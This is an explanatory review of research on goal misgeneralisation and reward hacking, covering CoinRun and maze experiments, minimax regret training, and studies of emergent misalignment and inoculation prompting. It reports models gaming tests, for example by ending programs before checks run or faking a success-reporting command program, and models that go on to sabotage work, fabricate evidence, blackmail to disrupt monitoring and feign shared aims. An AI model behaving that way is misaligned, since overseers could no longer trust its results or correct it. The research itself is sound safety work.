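The gains also don't last. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared several rewards based on a model's own certainty. These rewards improved reasoning early in training, sometimes by as much as rewards for correct answers did, but further training left the models worse than when they started. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little even at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy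 rose and then suddenly collapsed, because it had learned to give the same answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement.

Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar failure when they used an unchanged copy of the original model to measure confidence. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to end its answers with an easy problem that it had already solved. This raised the average confidence of the response while accuracy fell sharply. They avoided this failure by having the current model measure its own confidence, so the measure changed with the policy. The later experiments suggest that this only delays the collapse, since even an up-to-date measure of confidence contains no information about whether a confident answer is wrong.

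## How reward shapes the goals an agent pursues in new situations

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new task but does not pursue the intended goal. Improving those skills does not fix the problem, because it only helps the agent reach the wrong goal faster.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, the platform game in which Cobbe and colleagues nearly closed the generalisation gap by adding training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on computer-generated levels. The agents started on the left, and the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin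 and ran to the end of the level.

During training, collecting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward on every level. Adding more levels of the same kind, or a bonus for each step towards the coin, therefore could not have separated the two goals.

Agents that ignore the coin can still score fairly well because it often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it, so it may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

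Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralisation by what the agent does as well as by its score. They compare two explanations of its path τ. If the agent is pursuing some goal R, the probability of the path is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. A similar sum over policies with no goal gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid with the goal square moved, one policy walked to the square's old position, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. Its probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

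Changing the training levels corrected the goal without changing the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation reduced misses further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in new levels.

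A little variety in training does not always stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. In a maze game, Langosco's agents trained with cheese in the top right corner and later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though running to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

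### Goals that are easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that resemble the intended one but are simpler to recognise or achieved more often. When the reward is sparse, an agent may achieve many such goals more often than the intended one. In their game Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were already carrying.

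Marklund and colleagues showed that an agent can treat a means as an end when the designer rewards the means. Here, though, the agent received no reward for picking up keys. A process reward for doing so would presumably have strengthened its habit of collecting them, so it would not have remedied the sparse reward.

Having a learned value function (the critic) did not stop the CoinRun agents from pursuing the wrong goal either. The critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level than to scenes elsewhere, with no discernible difference when the coin was present. The critic and the policy had also learned slightly different goals. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's predictions peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 attempts in which it reached the wall.

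### Predicting goals from an agent's training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which goal an agent adopts when training leaves several open. The agents searched small mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape, receiving a reward of +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

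In the test, each maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first in 100 attempts. They added a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically.

Their choices were mostly coherent. Coherence here means that a single score V for each object is enough to predict every choice:

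$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both score differences are 1, so it should pick A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of each agent's pairs and correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had also trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

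Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco's agents had also favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time after training on a yellow line. Image-processing networks tend to favour shape, but the images evidently affect the choice too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that even the random seed can change the result.

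Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and partly blocked learning of the new one. For example, after training on red crosses, agents that had already learned to pursue a red object valued crosses much less than agents without the earlier training did.

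Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's choices from its list of training goals. The method replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's score is φ·Sw, where φ lists its features and the matrix S represents how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the agent confuses one feature with another. Training on an object raises its score to a fixed level, 1/τ. If training in each stage runs to completion, the change is

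$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the object's present score and the target, so an agent that already values part of the new goal has less left to learn. Suppose that all features are equally noticeable, that the agent never confuses them and that the target score is 2. Starting from zero, the method gives these values:

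| Training goals | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learns the crosses fully and forgets nothing about the diamonds. If the agent is trained on red diamonds first, a red cross already scores 1 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 0.5 each to red and to cross. Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, this second agent will pick the diamond 62% of the time, although its most recent training was on crosses.

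The researchers fitted 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and measured the method's error as the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing, and it rose only to 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting. A version that used only the last training goal had an error of 0.204, so including the earlier goals improved the predictions considerably. Including their order made little difference, since a version that treated all the goals as simultaneous had an error of 0.153 on the full set.

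All the agents had the same kind of network and learned with PPO in the same kind of maze, with one random seed per training history. Brown and Young hope to extend the method to language models, which also go through several stages of training, but haven't tested it on them.

### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Langosco's remedy was to include some levels in which the coin and the end of the level came apart. A designer who doesn't know which lookalike goal the agent might learn can't add such levels by hand. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to find them automatically by looking for levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses:

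$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy

$$\arg\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

where an adversary chooses the mix of levels Λ to make the agent's regret as large as possible.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training in practice doesn't find a perfect policy, and if it can end with any policy within a tolerance of 0.01 of the best, it can end with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of training levels that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner is no larger than the tolerance.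 If most levels after training are of this kind, the agent can fail most of the time.

An adversary can make the same agent fail immediately by presenting only levels with the cheese moved. Minimax regret provably avoids this failure if the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then be the best in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of levels it meets later.

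This guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce. Those must include revealing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. The bound is weaker for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, because it can't always avoid some regret.

The experiments used three grid games with a mouse: one where the cheese was usually in a corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. To produce the intended goal, ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so a share that works in one game can be too low in another.

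Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two kinds of adversary. One stored levels with high regret and returned to them, while the other also made random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every combination they tried worked when 1% of levels were revealing. When the editing adversary had access to the best possible return in each level, it was robust in all three games, even with one revealing level in 100,000. With no revealing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create some.

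In practice, nobody knows the best possible return, so researchers usually estimate it as the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, the revealing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return by luck. The estimate therefore missed much of the regret in those levels, and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

### When the reward pays for cheating

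The games above had correct rewards, but the agents earned less when the situation changed. When the reward is flawed, an agent can score highly by doing something its designer didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) relates it to goal misgeneralisation because in both cases a model gets better at a measure of success while moving further from the intended goal.

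Companies encounter reward hacking in real training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, describes agents that had to fix faulty programs and were rewarded if the programs then passed their tests. Some agents downloaded a published version that already contained the fix. The developers used another agent to look for such loopholes and kept closing them until it found no more.

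A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might also learn something about how to behave in general. Experiments on models trained by imitation first suggested this broader effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

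In August 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues tested the effect with reward hacking in *School of Reward Hacks*. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the models imitated made-up conversations in which an assistant exploited how its work was scored. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The models then exploited scoring in unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, and some, but not all, also misbehaved in other ways. Because the models learned by imitation, the study does not show what happens when a model learns to cheat from its own rewards.

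Yudelson and Ivanov recount an experiment from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model trained on real programming tasks from the company's own training learned to fool the tests. It then cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims. The researchers had told the model about the exploits, in its instructions or in specially written training documents, because Claude reportedly had great difficulty finding them unaided.

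### The same reward with different instructions

One remedy in MacDiarmid's study, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other bad behaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* with a publicly available 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions explained how to get past the tests, for example by ending the program before the checks ran. Within 24 rounds of GRPO, the model was cheating almost every time. It also became more willing to fabricate evidence against a colleague and to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system.

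Other copies of the model were trained on the same problems with the same reward, but their instructions stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They learned to cheat too, but their scores for wider misbehaviour were about the same as those of models that had never cheated. The instructions therefore made a large difference to how far the misbehaviour spread, even though the reward was the same.

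*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests a reason. If the instructions already ask for a trait, the model displays more of it from the start, so training doesn't have to change its general behaviour as much. That paper studied only imitation. Anthropic describes similar results from four other settings, also using imitation, with instructions such as "hard-code the answers that the tests expect". A related explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions may generalise from doing something bad to being a bad assistant, which is not a lesson it would draw from using an exploit it has permission to use.

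Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same view of reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then praised reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. Averaged over ten measures of misbehaviour, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36.

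Similar documents worked when they created a new association. The researchers wrote documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and models that later learned to cheat shifted towards that kind of moral reasoning. Jose and Stastny think that pretraining has already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that 200 million tokens were too few to break the link. Asking the model gave the wrong answer about how it would respond to further training, which is a problem for anyone checking a model's values.

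### Replications with weaker results

Other attempts to reproduce the spread of misbehaviour had weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute worked with four publicly available models. The models learned to exploit programming tests in most runs, but they misbehaved consistently in only one or two of the other situations. The table shows how often, in percent, the models misbehaved in runs where they learned to cheat.

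| Model and source of the exploits | Fabricated evidence against a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 18 | 1 |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 65 and 39 | 4 and 10 |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 27 | 7 |
| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 25 and 15 | 9 and 15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4 | 18 |

Runs of the same model differ by up to 26 points in the first column. Some of the misbehaviour had causes other than the exploits, because a comparison model trained on the same tasks with the exploits blocked drifted slightly in the same direction. Inoculation prompting brought no clear benefit in the one model it was tried on, and the most misbehaviour came from runs that used it.

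Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat spread very little to other behaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of programming tasks whose scoring could be exploited, and never told the models about the exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began, and once replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but mostly on ones that resembled their training, and they often gave up after one attempt. On tests of character and wider misbehaviour, they scored about the same as before training. This held even when instructions called cheating "profoundly unsafe" and the models cheated anyway.

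The researchers can't tell which difference from the earlier studies explains the result. Neither model was immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when they imitated bad examples. A model may learn separate tricks from varied exploits, but learn to see itself as a cheat from a few easily memorised ones. Telling a model about reward hacking in advance may also lead it to associate reward hacking with a villainous character. But Anthropic's tasks were probably at least as varied, and telling the models about exploits had only inconsistent effects in the UK study. The training may also have been too weak. A reader's comment on the post mentions several unpublished attempts that also failed. Their absence would make the published record look more alarming than it should.

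### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

A model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. That rose to 25.0% when the researchers asked it to answer the same questions in the form of computer code, and was still 22.3% for a model trained with only 20% insecure code. Another model, trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, gave harmful advice about fishing trips but not about road trips.

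Later training on good behaviour had the same weakness. The models answered ordinary questions well but could still misbehave in code-like settings, even after 10,000 harmless examples. After inoculation prompting, a model could also misbehave when its instructions resembled the inoculating sentence, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but still present when models learned from their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning.

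These experiments used imitation, and Dubiński and colleagues call their setup small-scale and artificial. Even so, the experiments make both null results and apparent remedies harder to interpret. A null result such as Yudelson and Ivanov's might change if the test questions were closer to the training tasks, and a remedy that appears to work might have hidden the problem instead of removing it.

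### From constructed settings to deployed models

It is unclear how much these experiments predict about the models people use, because the constructed settings differ from commercial training in ways that could make the results more or less applicable. Jose and Stastny made it impossible to succeed honestly, which few developers would do on purpose, and commercial models get much more training on how to behave. But companies also train on far more tasks, and a flaw in any of them could reward something unintended.

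Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist may not transfer to language models either. Jose and Stastny cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of early training on material about good behaviour often didn't survive later training. Brown and Young's mazes used one simple reward per stage, whereas a language model's later training can contradict its earlier training in many ways at once.

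*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* adds that the instructions may need to describe complex traits in detail. That would limit the method to problems a developer already understands well.

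Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models misbehave mainly because training rewards them inaccurately on tasks that are hard to check, and that inoculation prompting and character training have not overcome this. It expresses less confidence that better scoring would be enough, because even if every training task were scored correctly, some might still favour a model that aims to look successful, and the model could carry that aim into its work for users.
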